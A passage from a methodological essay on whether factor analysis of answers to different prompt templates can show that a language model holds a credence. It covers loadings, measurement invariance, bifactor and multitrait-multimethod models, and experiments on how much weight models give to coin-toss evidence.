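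We can work out from the published figures that, with "incorrect" and "invalid", the model said "yes" to about one in eight of the conclusions that followed from their premises and 54% of those that didn't. With "not correct" and "not valid", it said "yes" to about 96% of the conclusions that followed and still 54% of the others. So the relationship between validity and saying "yes" changed direction. This needn't be a failure of reasoning, since a person could also take "Is it not correct that...?" as an invitation to agree. But an analyst who reversed the sign of the "not correct" and "not valid" column without checking its loading would have made a usable template misleading.

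### Stretched and compressed answers

The reference template's predicted log-odds are spread 2.5 times as widely as those of the template with the lower loading, but we can't tell whether the reference template exaggerates the differences between the model's credences or the other template understates them.

Comparing the answers with the truth doesn't settle this either, because it measures calibration. Suppose that 65% of propositions with a factor value of 1 are true, as are 35% of those with a value of −1. The low-loading template is then well calibrated and the reference template is overconfident. If the shares were 82% and 18%, the reference template would be well calibrated instead. The loadings are the same in both cases, and the model's credences may be too, because credences can be wrong about the world.

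The right correction for calibration also varies. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that stretching the log-odds of a language model's forecasts made the forecasts more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), stretching the log-odds by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, made accuracy slightly worse. Forecasts for a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and stretching also increased the error in their sum by 61%. For example, if a model gives a claim .60 and its negation .50, stretching raises the sum from 1.10 to 1.17.

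Such a correction would multiply the template's unstandardized loading by 1.73 but leave its *standardized* loading unchanged, because it stretches the residuals in the same proportion. If the factor has a standard deviation of 1, the standardized loading is the unstandardized loading divided by the standard deviation of the template's answers. It measures how closely the answers follow the factor, whereas the unstandardized loading measures how far they move with it. A template with an unstandardized loading of 0.6 and a residual standard deviation of 0.2 has a standardized loading of .95, while a template with 1.5 for both has a standardized loading of only .71. The first template is the better indicator of the factor, even though its answers are compressed, and it would get more weight in a factor score.

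### What the residual contains

Two templates can both follow the reference line but have different residual standard deviations, such as 0.3 and 1.5. For propositions with a factor value of 1, about two-thirds of the answers will then fall between .77 and .86 under the more precise template, and between .50 and .95 under the other.

A large residual variance means that much of what the template measures is specific to it, which is not the same as random noise. Dai and Wang (2026, *Beyond 0–100*) tested six models on three datasets and found that the three most common numbers made up 78–92% of all confidence ratings on a 0–100 scale. A model may write "90" every time for credences of both .87 and .93, in which case repeating the prompt won't recover the difference. Changing the scale might recover it. They found that 0–20 ratings distinguished right from wrong answers better than 0–100 ratings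 did, after allowing for the models' accuracy.

### Why a high loading isn't enough

A high standardized loading means a template measures what the templates have in common. If most of them share a contaminant, the best measure of credence can have the lowest loading.

Suppose three templates each correlate .8 with how familiar a proposition sounds and .3 with the model's credence, and familiarity and credence are uncorrelated. A fourth template correlates .9 with credence and 0 with familiarity. The first three then correlate .73 with each other and .27 with the fourth. A one-factor model fits these correlations perfectly, with loadings of .85 for the first three templates and .32 for the fourth, but the factor correlates only .35 with credence. A researcher could not tell from the fit or the loadings that the factor mostly reflects familiarity, and dropping the template with the lowest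 loading would remove the best measure of credence.

Some evidence suggests that confidence prompts can share a source of distortion. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies internal components that inflate the confidence a model states. In Qwen2.5 3B, six to eight of the ten most important components stayed the same across three rewordings of the confidence question. This result comes from one small model, and the overlap doesn't measure how much the components affect loadings. The components would contaminate the factor only if they inflated confidence in some propositions more than in others.

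Near-copies of a template can also take over the factor. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two almost identical instructions to rate confidence from 0 to 1, and the ratings correlated between .84 and .88 in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. Suppose we add three near-copies of T4 to the running example. They correlate .86 with T4 and with each other, and they correlate with T1, T2 and T3 exactly as T4 does. A least-squares fit then gives:

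| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading with four templates | .90 | .80 | .70 | .60 |
| Loading after adding three copies of T4 | .70 | .63 | .56 | .89 |

T4 has gone from the worst indicator to the best, although none of the original answers has changed.

A common check for near-copies is to look for pairs of templates whose residuals correlate at least .2 above the average for all pairs, a guideline that *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) follows for test questions. In this example, the residuals of any two copies correlate about .30, so the check finds them. But the residuals of T1 and T2 correlate about .50, because the copies have shifted the factor away from what T1 and T2 share. An analyst who looked only for the largest residual correlation would mistake T1 and T2 for near-copies. Grouping templates by wording before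 fitting the model, then keeping one from each group or averaging each group into a single column, is safer.

### Does a template work the same way for every topic?

So far, each template has had one line for all propositions. *Measurement invariance* is the condition that the line stays the same across groups, such as topics, contexts or language models. *Position* (2025) gives Meredith's definition from 1993, which requires that

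$$P(x \mid f, \text{group}) = P(x \mid f)$$

Once we know the factor value $f$, knowing the group should give us no more information about the answer $x$. In item response theory, a question that violates this condition shows *differential item functioning*.

Suppose a template asks "Is it an established fact that...?", and training has made the model more cautious about medical claims than about historical ones. The loading is 1.5 for both topics, but the intercepts differ:

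| Topic | Line (log-odds) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −0.6 + 1.5 × factor | .11 | .35 | .71 |
| History | 0.6 + 1.5 × factor | .29 | .65 | .89 |

If the analyst uses a single intercept of 0, an average medical proposition appears to have a factor value of −0.4 and an average historical one a value of 0.4. The template creates a gap of 0.8 between propositions in which the model is equally confident. If this template contributed a quarter of the estimate and the others were unaffected, the gap would shrink to 0.2.

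If every template had the same shift, the whole gap would remain and no statistical test could detect the shift, because the data would look exactly as if the model found the medical propositions less likely. Tests for differential item functioning therefore need at least one template that the analyst assumes works the same way in both topics.

Comparing average answers isn't enough, since the medical propositions might really be less likely. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) therefore doesn't interpret differences between models' questionnaire answers in Chinese and English as differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* adjusts for the latent variable, in this case ability. In that study, 48.3% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark and 31.8% of those in MMLU functioned differently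 in other languages than in English. The average shifts in difficulty were 1.14 and 1.50 in log-odds, so a gap of about 1.2, like that between the medical and historical intercepts, is realistic, at least for ability.

Different violations have different effects on factor scores:

| What differs between topics | Effect if the analyst assumes it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Intercept | Scores in one topic are all too high or too low by the same amount. Comparisons within a topic still work, but comparisons between topics don't. |
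| Loading | Differences between propositions look too large or too small in one topic. |
| Residual variance | Scores aren't systematically too high or too low, but their weights and margins of error are wrong. |
| Which templates measure the same thing | The topics have no common factor on which to compare scores. |

For example, if a template's loading is 1.5 for history but only 0.75 for medicine, a medical proposition with a factor value of 2 will appear to have a value of 1, and one with a value of −2 will appear to have a value of −1.

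An apparent difference in loading can also come from fitting the wrong curve. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) describes a model of human judgment that cuts off log-odds at an upper and a lower bound. T4's verbal labels have a similar limit. In a topic full of obvious truths, most of T4's answers would be at the top label and its line would look nearly flat, even if the template worked the same way in every topic. Giving each topic its own loading would hide this ceiling effect.

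When only the intercepts differ, an analyst can estimate one loading for all topics and a separate intercept for each. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a similar structure to calibrate forecasts on questions from nine sources. The sources share a slope, but each has its own offset, which a penalty keeps small unless the data clearly support a larger one. That model is fitted to outcomes, but the same structure would work for topics in a factor model.

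Invariance can also fail between language models and people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes how Dorner and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to three language models. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 points on the rating scale, and the factor structure found in people didn't fit their answers. So parameters estimated for one respondent, whether a person or a model, may not apply to another.

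### Can wording predict how a template will behave?

It would save a lot of work if we could tell from a template's wording what its parameters will be. Several studies from 2026 look for effects of wording, but none of them estimates loadings on a credence. (Choi and colleagues estimated a discrimination for each version of a judging prompt, but their latent variable was quality.)

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each statement with 3,125 prompts, combining five personas with five versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the statement and the symbols for the answer options. On the main questionnaire, varying these four components with the persona fixed shifted the distribution of answers by an average of 0.5 to 1.05 points on a five-point scale.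 In most models, instructions and option symbols had larger effects than paraphrases of the persona or the statement.

This doesn't necessarily mean that wording matters less in a statement than in an instruction, because the instructions vary more. The paraphrases of statements are very close, such as "Is talkative" and "Has a lot to say". Among the instructions, one includes an example about enjoying time with others, and another puts the statement before the answer options instead of after them.

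Schwager and colleagues also calculate an "artifact share", the part of the explained variation that comes from the four components other than the persona. It exceeded 50% for many statements, including some in the largest models. But it compares the sum of four components with the persona alone. If the persona explained 20% of the variation and each of the others explained 6%, the artifact share would be 55%, even though the persona explained more than three times as much as any other component.

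The main limitation for a factor model is that the artifact share doesn't separate the effects of the intercept, the loading and the residuals, any of which could change the distribution of answers.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for specific features that make prompts more consistent. They used five language models as judges on 12 datasets, with an original prompt and four paraphrases for each type of judgment. They then classified the prompts on six dimensions:

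- how the prompt describes the judge's role
- whether it gives a command or describes a task
- how it lays out the criteria
- how strictly it specifies the output format
- how much context it gives
- its vocabulary and level of formality

Subasic and colleagues tested whether features of a prompt predicted how well different models agreed when they used it. To compare the results with chance, they shuffled the prompts' classifications 10,000 times among prompts for the same task. Only strictness about the output format initially predicted agreement better than chance. That result disappeared when they controlled for the other features, and strictness had almost no effect in a set of prompts written to vary it.

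This is weak evidence that wording has no predictable effects. With only five prompts in a typical group, even random classifications explained between 26% and 48% of the variation on average, so a real effect would have to be large to be detectable. Agreement between models is also the wrong outcome for our purpose, because a strict format that lowered every model's ratings by one point would change the intercepts but not how well the models agree.

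Subasic and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−.11) between how similar two prompts were in meaning and how well their ratings agreed. But nearly all the pairs had similarity scores between .92 and .95, so similarity varied too little to predict much. The result does show that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee agreement.

Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, had more success with 9,000 prompts for a single task, classifying software requirements as functional or non-functional. Features such as the number of compound nouns, word length and the use of conjunctions predicted about 40% of the variance in performance, averaged over five small models. The most important features were similar across models.

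However, the 9,000 prompts were variations on 100 original pairs of definitions. Motger and colleagues tested their predictions on prompts left out of the training data, but they apparently didn't keep variations on the same original together. The predictor could therefore have learned which definitions work well instead of which kinds of wording do. Some features also reflect content. For instance, many of the long words were names of software qualities such as "maintainability".

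A better test for credences would combine features such as answer format, response scale and negation in different ways across several dozen templates, and estimate each template's parameters. If those features predicted the intercepts and loadings of new templates, analysts could use them to choose prompts in advance. Until someone runs such a test, analysts have to estimate each template's parameters from the model's answers to it.

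## What would a second factor imply for the model's credence?

One factor explains all six correlations in the running example. Suppose now that T3 and T4, the two templates that ask the language model to report its confidence, correlate .62 instead of .42, and nothing else changes. The tetrad products become

$$r_{12}r_{34} = .72 \times .62 = .4464, \qquad r_{13}r_{24} = r_{14}r_{23} = .3024$$

A single factor would make all three equal, so the data now need something more.

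If the extra agreement between T3 and T4 comes from the reporting format, the average has become a worse measure of what all four templates share, even though alpha has risen from .835 to .853. The general factor still contributes 3.0² = 9 to the variance of the total score, but the total variance has grown from 10.70 to 11.10, so the factor's share has fallen from .841 to .811.

### Three models that fit equally well

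In a *bifactor model*, every template loads on a general factor, and a group of templates can also load on a specific factor that is unrelated to the general one:

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + s_j m_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $g$ is the general factor, $m$ is the specific factor, and $s_j$ is zero for templates outside the group. If T3 and T4 form the group, the general loadings stay at .9, .8, .7 and .6, and the product of the two specific loadings must be .20. The correlations determine only this product, so we can set both loadings to √.20, or about .45. We call this the reporting-format model.

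A *correlated-factors model* has no general factor. T1 and T2 measure one factor, T3 and T4 measure another, and the two factors have a correlation of $\phi$. Each correlation between formats is then the product of two loadings and $\phi$, while the correlations within a format don't involve $\phi$. Dividing the tetrad products therefore cancels the loadings:

$$\phi^2 = \frac{.3024}{.4464} = .677, \qquad \phi = .82$$

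Another model, for token format, is a bifactor model in which T1 and T2 share a specific factor. Its general loadings are .74, .66, .85 and .73. T1 and T2 correlate more than the .74 × .66 = .49 that the general factor implies, and the specific factor accounts for the difference.

All three models have nine free parameters and reproduce the six correlations exactly. Which of the bifactor models we choose makes little difference to the Baikal proposition, whose score is 1.04 under one and 1.03 under the other, because its four answers agree. It matters much more if the formats disagree. Take a proposition that is 1.5 standard deviations above average under T1 and T2 but exactly average under T3 and T4:

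| | Weight of T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | Factor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting-format model | 55% | 26% | 13% | 7% | 1.27 |
| Token-format model | 20% | 9% | 47% | 24% | 0.47 |

An analyst who calls the general factor the model's credence would attribute very different credences to the model in these two cases, and the correlations give no reason to prefer either.

### Rotation

The problem gets worse if every template can load on both factors. We can then replace the factors with mixtures of them, which is called *rotation*. For example, start from the reporting-format model and define

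$$g' = .82g + .57m, \qquad m' = .57g - .82m$$

| | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading on $g$ | .90 | .80 | .70 | .60 |
| Loading on $m$ | 0 | 0 | .45 | .45 |
| Loading on $g'$ | .74 | .66 | .83 | .75 |
| Loading on $m'$ | .52 | .46 | .04 | −.02 |

Both pairs of factors imply the same correlations, but $m$ looks like a reporting factor and $m'$ like a token factor. Software usually picks the rotation with the simplest pattern of loadings, but here two rotations with opposite interpretations are about equally simple. Bernaards, in *Bifactor Rotation and Reliability Coefficients*, calls such tools aids to thinking rather than decision procedures, because their interpretation depends on theory.

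An analyst can prevent rotation by fixing some loadings in advance. Smolin and Wilder did this in their two-dimensional model by letting the numerical probability depend only on the first dimension. If they had restricted a different output in this way, the first dimension would have had a different meaning. Their two-dimensional model did not improve prediction.

### How much of the score is general?

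*Hierarchical omega* is the share of the total score's variance that comes from the general factor. In the reporting-format model, it is .811. *Total omega* also includes variance from the specific factors. The format factor contributes (.45 + .45)², or about .80, so total omega is 9.80/11.10 = .883. The difference between the two coefficients is the share of variance that is reliable but specific to a format.

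The gap between alpha and hierarchical omega can be much larger. *Motor action observation evaluation questionnaire* reports an alpha of .85, a total omega of .915 and a hierarchical omega of only .548 for a questionnaire given to people with and without back pain. Adding templates can also widen the gap. If we combined T1 and T2 with ten templates that each had T3's loadings on both factors, alpha would be .96 and hierarchical omega only .76.

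*Multidimensionality and Structural Coefficient Bias in Structural Equation Modeling* (Reise, Scheines and colleagues, 2013) examines hierarchical omega as a sign of whether data are "unidimensional enough" for a one-factor model. It also considers the *explained common variance*, which is the general factor's share of the variance that templates have in common. In the reporting-format model, this share is 2.30/2.70 = .85. But both indices assume that the bifactor model is correct. Under the token-format model, hierarchical omega is .80, almost the same as before, although the general factor now mostly reflects different templates. A high value therefore means that one factor dominates the score, but it doesn't identify that factor.

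### Why a good bifactor fit is weak evidence

Researchers often choose a bifactor model because it fits better than its rivals. According to *Evaluating bifactor models*, they usually emphasise the better fit and often don't examine indices such as omega. But better fit is weaker evidence for a bifactor model because these models fit so many kinds of data. CRESST (2017), a research centre for educational testing, summarises an experiment in which Bonifay and Cai fitted several models to 1,000 random datasets. The bifactor model tended to fit any possible data, while a one-dimensional item response model rarely fitted well, even though it had one more free parameter.

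Bonifay, Cai and colleagues repeated the exercise in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, using 10,000 random correlation matrices for 16 variables. They compared three bifactor models with 48 free parameters each. The model with three specific factors met their criterion for 41.7% of the matrices, compared with 35.0% for four and 29.6% for five. With fewer specific factors, each covers a larger group of variables, which contains more pairs. The three models could therefore account for correlation that the general factor leaves unexplained in 35, 24 and 18 of the 120 pairs, respectively.

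In psychiatry, hundreds of studies supported a general factor of mental illness, the "p-factor", mostly by showing that a bifactor model fitted well. But the loadings were inconsistent across studies, and some of the specific factors were unreliable or had zero or negative loadings. The repeated good fit did not amount to replication, because such a flexible model would have fitted in any case.

Bader and Moshagen dispute that the bifactor structure is unusually flexible. After fitting common models to three million random matrices, they attributed its advantage to the number of free parameters, which indices such as RMSEA already take into account. Bonifay and colleagues reply that those comparisons didn't hold the number of parameters constant. But their own results don't show that every bifactor model has an unfair advantage. A bifactor variant and a correlated-factors model, each with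 42 parameters, both met the fit criterion for about a quarter of the matrices. The criterion was very lenient, corresponding to an RMSEA above .20, and many of the random matrices contained negative correlations that we wouldn't expect between sensible templates.

In that bifactor variant, which Eid and colleagues proposed, the analyst chooses one group of templates as the reference and gives it no specific factor. The reporting-format model uses T1 and T2 as the reference, and the token-format model uses T3 and T4. The general factor then represents whatever the reference group measures. This is useful for prompts because the analyst has to defend the choice of reference group openly.

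Pooling propositions from different topics can also produce a spurious specific factor. Strauss and Preacher discuss how clustered data can look like a bifactor structure. Suppose T3 and T4 correlate .42 within medicine and within history, but both produce answers 1.45 standard deviations lower for medical propositions than for historical ones, perhaps because training made the model cautious about medical opinions. With equal numbers of propositions from each topic, their overall correlation is .62. The increase comes from the difference between the two topics, not from agreement about individual propositions, and it would disappear if we analysed each topic separately.

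### Measuring more than one thing in more than one way

So far, all the templates ask whether a proposition is true. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argue that every test combines the content it is supposed to measure with a procedure that could also measure something else, so one can't separate a trait from a method without varying both.

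In their example, people's attitudes toward their father and toward their boss correlated .64 when both were measured by interview. This was poor evidence of a general attitude to authority, because attitudes toward the boss measured by interview and by a checklist of traits correlated −.10. The interview method could therefore have produced much of the .64.

For prompts, we could ask both whether each proposition is true and whether most people have heard it. Both questions work in T1's format and in T3's. Here are some invented correlations across propositions:

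| | Truth, token | Truth, percentage | Familiarity, token | Familiarity, percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, token | 1 | .63 | .35 | .20 |
| Truth, percentage | .63 | 1 | .22 | .45 |
| Familiarity, token | .35 | .22 | 1 | .58 |
| Familiarity, percentage | .20 | .45 | .58 | 1 |

Campbell and Fiske look for four things. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate substantially, as they do here (.63 and .58). These correlations should be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method (.20 and .22), and also higher than those between different traits measured by the same method (.35 and .45). Finally, the traits should correlate in the same pattern whichever methods the analyst uses, but checking this properly requires at least three traits.

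The matrix also helps us choose between the two bifactor models. If the templates are about equally reliable, sharing the token format adds roughly .14 to the correlation between truth and familiarity, and sharing the percentage format adds roughly .24. Both formats contaminate the answers, but the percentage format does so more. We couldn't have learned this from the four original templates, because either a credence or a shared format would make their answers about truth agree.

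This doesn't fully settle what the factors are, because Campbell and Fiske showed that traits and methods can be swapped. In the data they used, three tests of social intelligence, based on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated only .23 to .31 with each other. But if we treat comprehension as the trait and social or abstract content as the method, the two comprehension tests correlate .48. They conclude that the distinction between trait and method depends on what the tester wants to measure, so a tendency to agree is a nuisance in one study and the subject of another.

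Most published applications to language models study differences between models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts the method to 56 benchmarks, and *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* applies it to personality scores. Both use correlations across models, so they can't separate the factors within a single model. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a design closer to what we need, which holds the trait fixed and varies whether the prompt is direct, paraphrased or in another language.

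### How to identify a second factor

To give a second factor a name, an analyst has to change the supposed cause and see whether the factor behaves accordingly.

| Possible second factor | What to vary | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Put questions about several attributes in every format | Answers in one format agree more, even about different attributes |
| Agreement with affirmative wording | Ask whether each claim is true and whether it is false | Claims that get more "yes" answers than expected to one question also do so to the other |
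| Answering in a role | Use each template with no role and with several assigned roles | Answers shift on propositions about which the role implies a different view |
| Subject matter | Use every template in every topic | The extra correlation disappears within topics |
| Weight of evidence | Add the same new evidence after equal answers | Some answers consistently move further than others, whichever template measures them |

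*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) crosses two of these causes, response format and wording. Language models estimated how likely a hypothesis was before and after receiving a new piece of information. They gave either one estimate or five weighted estimates, and the prompt presented the information either as something learned or as something that "someone said". Asking for five estimates made answers at the ends of the scale less common in all 15 setups, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. Hearsay wording reduced movement in the expected direction in 13 of them, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. The crossed design separates the effect of format from the effect of wording. But a format can make every answer less extreme without creating a second factor. A second factor requires the format's effect to differ between propositions, and to do so in a similar way across templates that share the format.

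A lean toward "yes" forms a factor only if it is stronger for some propositions than for others. A constant lean only changes intercepts. Suppose the model's credence has a variance of 1 in log-odds, the lean has a variance of .25, the residuals have a variance of .5, and all three are uncorrelated. Two affirmative templates then correlate .71. An affirmative template and a reversed one correlate only .43, even after we reverse the sign of the latter, because this aligns the credence but gives the lean opposite signs in the two templates. Markon (2019) notes that bifactor models have become central to modelling such effects. In a study of 106 mental-health questions, *Measurement Invariance in Longitudinal Bifactor Models* gives positive wording its own factor for this reason, instead of only recoding the answers.

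Question order can also create factors. *The Dimensionality of the 19-Item Copenhagen Burnout Inventory Adapted for Students* warns that apparent subscales may partly reflect parallel wording, or similar questions placed close together. Analysts can avoid order effects by putting each template in a separate conversation.

Roles are harder to interpret. If a model says that the stars influence personality when it plays an astrologer, but not otherwise, the role evidently affected the answer. But the answer without a role may not be the model's own, because training gives chat models a default character, and a prompt such as "answer for yourself" may call up that character. The experiment can show that answers depend on the role. Showing that one of them is the model's own would take further evidence, such as which answers guide the model's choices across many roles.

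### Equal answers can have different weight

Of the possible second factors, the weight of evidence is the least like a response habit. Someone who begins by considering all biases of a coin equally likely should give heads a probability of .50 after seeing one head in two tosses or twenty heads in forty. The credence is the same, but the evidence has more weight in the second case, so one more head should raise the probability only to .51, compared with .60 in the first.

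Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured both in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model information about a coin in several ways, including:

- a written-out record of 8 to 64 tosses
- a summary of the same tosses, such as the number of heads and tails
- a probability reported by a source
- an instruction to assume a probability

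They then measured the model's prediction in two ways. The *continuation* is the probability the model gives to heads as the next item in the sequence. The *estimate* is its answer when asked for either the expected number of heads in the next hundred tosses or the chance of heads on the next toss. They then added new tosses, usually sixteen with 25% or 75% heads, and measured the prediction again.

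To calculate the weight, they fitted the updated predictions with a straight line:

$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

Here $\pi$ is the proportion of heads in the original information, $\kappa$ is the proportion in the $m$ new tosses, and $w$ is the weight of the original information, measured in new tosses. An ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones has $a$ = .780 and $S$ = .195, so $w$ = 64. If a template compresses all probabilities equally, the slopes $a$ and $S$ shrink by the same factor and $w$ stays the same. A low loading therefore can't explain differences in $w$.

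For an ideal observer, a record and its summary are equivalent. Li and colleagues took records and summaries of 64 tosses that led to estimates within .02 of each other, and added the same sixteen tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran locally, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary. In Qwen3.8 27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record. Only Qwen3 32B treated them alike, and that depended on the question:

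| Weight of 64 tosses | Record, heads in 100 tosses | Summary, heads in 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 20 | 8.7 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the 64 tosses counted as between 20 and 53 tosses when presented as a record and between 9 and 151 when presented as a summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When models reasoned first, three of them wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. For these three, the 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 in either form. Their answers followed the written total even when they had miscounted.

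Li and colleagues propose that the models recompute the weight of the evidence behind an answer from the text each time, rather than keeping a count of it. Some evidence for this comes from *steering*, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activations. In two models with 8 billion parameters, steering could make the model predict what it would have predicted from a different record. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the steering effect remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with over 40% of the effect of real records. In Qwen3.8 27B, the steered prediction lasted about as well as a real one, so the proposal fits some models better than others. Li and colleagues also fixed predictions in advance for the larger models. Five of the six about what determines the weight held, but only three of the eight about its form did.

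A factor model fitted to ordinary templates could miss weight entirely, because all the templates measure the current answer. To detect weight, we would need to add columns for answers after new evidence. Suppose an ideal observer sees sixteen new tosses. Its answers after 75% heads and after 25% heads would differ by .10 if the original evidence was 64 tosses, and by .31 if it was 8. That difference could indicate weight.

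These indicators may not share a factor, though. If weight were a stable factor, evidence that counts for a lot under one question should also count for a lot under the other. In Qwen3 32B, the summary counted five times as much as the record under one question and slightly less than the record under the other. The experiments also used coins described in the prompt, whereas the model's credence about Lake Baikal comes from training, and nobody has shown that the weight of that credence behaves the same way.

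### From factors to credences

A method factor is the least damaging result for someone who wants to attribute a single credence to the model. If experiments confirmed that T3 and T4 agree more because of their format, we could estimate the general factor and leave out the format factor. In the reporting-format model, the standard deviation of the uncertainty about a proposition is .35, only slightly more than the .34 in the original example. If this interpretation is right, templates in a new format should correlate with the old ones in proportion to their general loadings, and the general factor, not the format factor, should predict choices made in other formats.

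But researchers can apply the label "method" to anything inconvenient. Kumaran found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand behind an answer even where it doesn't predict whether the answer is right. A researcher who wants accurate forecasts might call this contamination, while another might regard readiness to act on an answer as part of believing it. Campbell and Fiske's design can show that reporting templates share this tendency, but deciding whether the tendency is part of credence requires a theory of credence.

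Two substantive factors would suggest that the model has two attitudes, or one kind of attitude that depends on context. A model might treat a proposition as likely when continuing a text and as unlikely when answering a question. A correlation of .82 between the factors doesn't establish this, because a single credence combined with a format effect can produce the same correlation. The evidence would be stronger if each factor responded to something that did not affect the other, and if the two factors predicted different choices.

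The smaller models in the coin experiments come close to meeting the first of these conditions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the continuation followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of .74 and a reported probability with a slope of .01. The estimate hardly responded to the record (.02) but followed the reported probability. Li and colleagues conclude that the smaller models have at best one degree of belief for each way of measuring it. But the two answers may differ because the model uses different information for each, not because it has two settled attitudes. After Qwen3 8B wrote out a count of the heads, its estimate followed the record with a slope of .96. If a short calculation brings the two answers together, it seems odd to describe them as separate opinions about the coin before that calculation.

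Another risk of tying credences to contexts is that an analyst could explain away any inconsistency by adding another context. The analyst should therefore use few contexts and fix them before looking at the answers. The contexts should also contain the same evidence, since two credences under different evidence need no special explanation. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, distinguishes rewording that preserves the information from changes to the evidence, which ought to change the probability.

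Correlated clusters might instead suggest what philosophers call an *imprecise credence*, an attitude better represented by a range of probabilities than by any single number. If token probabilities cluster around .60 for some proposition and reports cluster around .85, one might say that the model's credence is the range from .60 to .85. But the same answers could come from a precise credence of .75 and two biased formats, just as two faulty thermometers can give different readings of the same temperature.

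An imprecise credence should affect choices within a single format. Take a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. On a common view of imprecise credence, a model with the range above may decline both to buy and to sell the ticket at any price between 60 and 85 cents. A model that has a precise credence of .75 and maximizes expected winnings would buy at 70 cents and sell at 80. But a model that tends to avoid bets would also decline both. An analyst could check for this by offering the same bets on whether a ball drawn from an urn is red, when 75% of the balls are red. Reluctance to bet should produce a similar gap between buying and selling prices there, but an imprecise credence about the original proposition should not. Low evidential weight also differs from imprecision, since someone who has seen one head in two tosses can have a credence of exactly .50 in heads.

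Finally, the factors might change whenever the analyst replaces some templates with others that seem equally good, or draws new propositions from the same topics. There would then be no common quantity to call a credence, and a number from one template would describe only the response to that template. This instability would count against attributing a credence even if a flexible model fitted each dataset well.

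However, poor measurement can produce the same pattern. Ceiling effects, unreliable formats and pooled data can all cause the low correlations between formats that some studies report, and loadings estimated from a few hundred propositions vary by chance. Some instability also disappears when the analyst groups answers by meaning. In Dixon's example, the model gives "urgent review" a probability of .45 and "immediate escalation" .15 under one wording, and .20 and .40 under another, but the total is .60 both times. Instability would be persuasive evidence only if it remained after such corrections, in formats where the model answers consistently across alternative wordings.

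Even then, the conclusion might apply only to direct answers. In the coin experiments, writing out the counts removed most of the differences between a record and its summary. So a model could lack a stable credence before it reasons but form one while reasoning.

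## Does a well-fitting single factor show that the model has a credence?

A credence is only one possible explanation for why a language model's answers have something in common. This is true even in the best case, where a one-factor model fits templates in many formats and also fits new templates and new topics.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, separate two claims that researchers often conflate. The *basic* factor model only accounts for the correlations among the indicators. The *structural* model adds that the latent variable causes the indicators, that anything else affects them only by changing the latent variable, and that the indicators have no effects of their own. A good fit supports only the basic model, because indicators with separate causes and effects can still correlate in the way one factor predicts. But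 we assume something like the structural model when we say that a language model accepted a bet because of its credence.

### Any competent reader might give the same answers

The answers in the kidney experiment could correlate just because they all follow the patient's profile, as any competent reader's answers would. For a free-standing proposition like the one about Lake Baikal, they could correlate because they all follow the truth.

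We can test whether the factor reflects only the evidence by adding a second language model's answers. If it does, those answers should load on it as highly as the first model's. Suppose T1 and T2 correlate .72 within the first model, but the first model's T1 correlates only .50 with the second model's T2. If the templates have the same loadings in both models, the two models' factors correlate .50/.72 = .69. If we hold the second model's factor fixed, T1 and T2 still correlate .57 in the first model. The evidence, as reflected in the second model's answers, can't explain this remaining correlation. If the correlation between models had also been .72, no correlation would have remained.

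Even then, the first model could still have credences. Two good doctors may give nearly the same probability for every patient, and we would still say that each believes the probability they give. The result would only mean that we can't use these propositions to distinguish the model's opinion from the one any good reader would form.

Propositions that the model gets wrong are more useful. If the model overrates the same false claims under every template, and other models don't, neither the truth nor a competent reading of the evidence explains the agreement across templates. Smolin and Wilder gave nine models the same cases, so data for this comparison already exist.

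### A shared habit of answering

The factor could also be a habit that affects every answer. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, found a very broad component of this kind. They gave 50 language models 45 questionnaires written for people, on subjects including personality, anxiety, empathy and political attitudes. They scored each model on each questionnaire and then looked for what the 45 scores had in common.

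The first principal component explained 47.1% of the variance in the scores, and the second explained 12.0%. Ignoring signs, 32 of the 45 scores correlated above .50 with the first component, including those for empathy (.95), mindfulness (.94) and need for closure (.91). Psychologists built these questionnaires to measure different traits, so the component can't simply be one of those traits.

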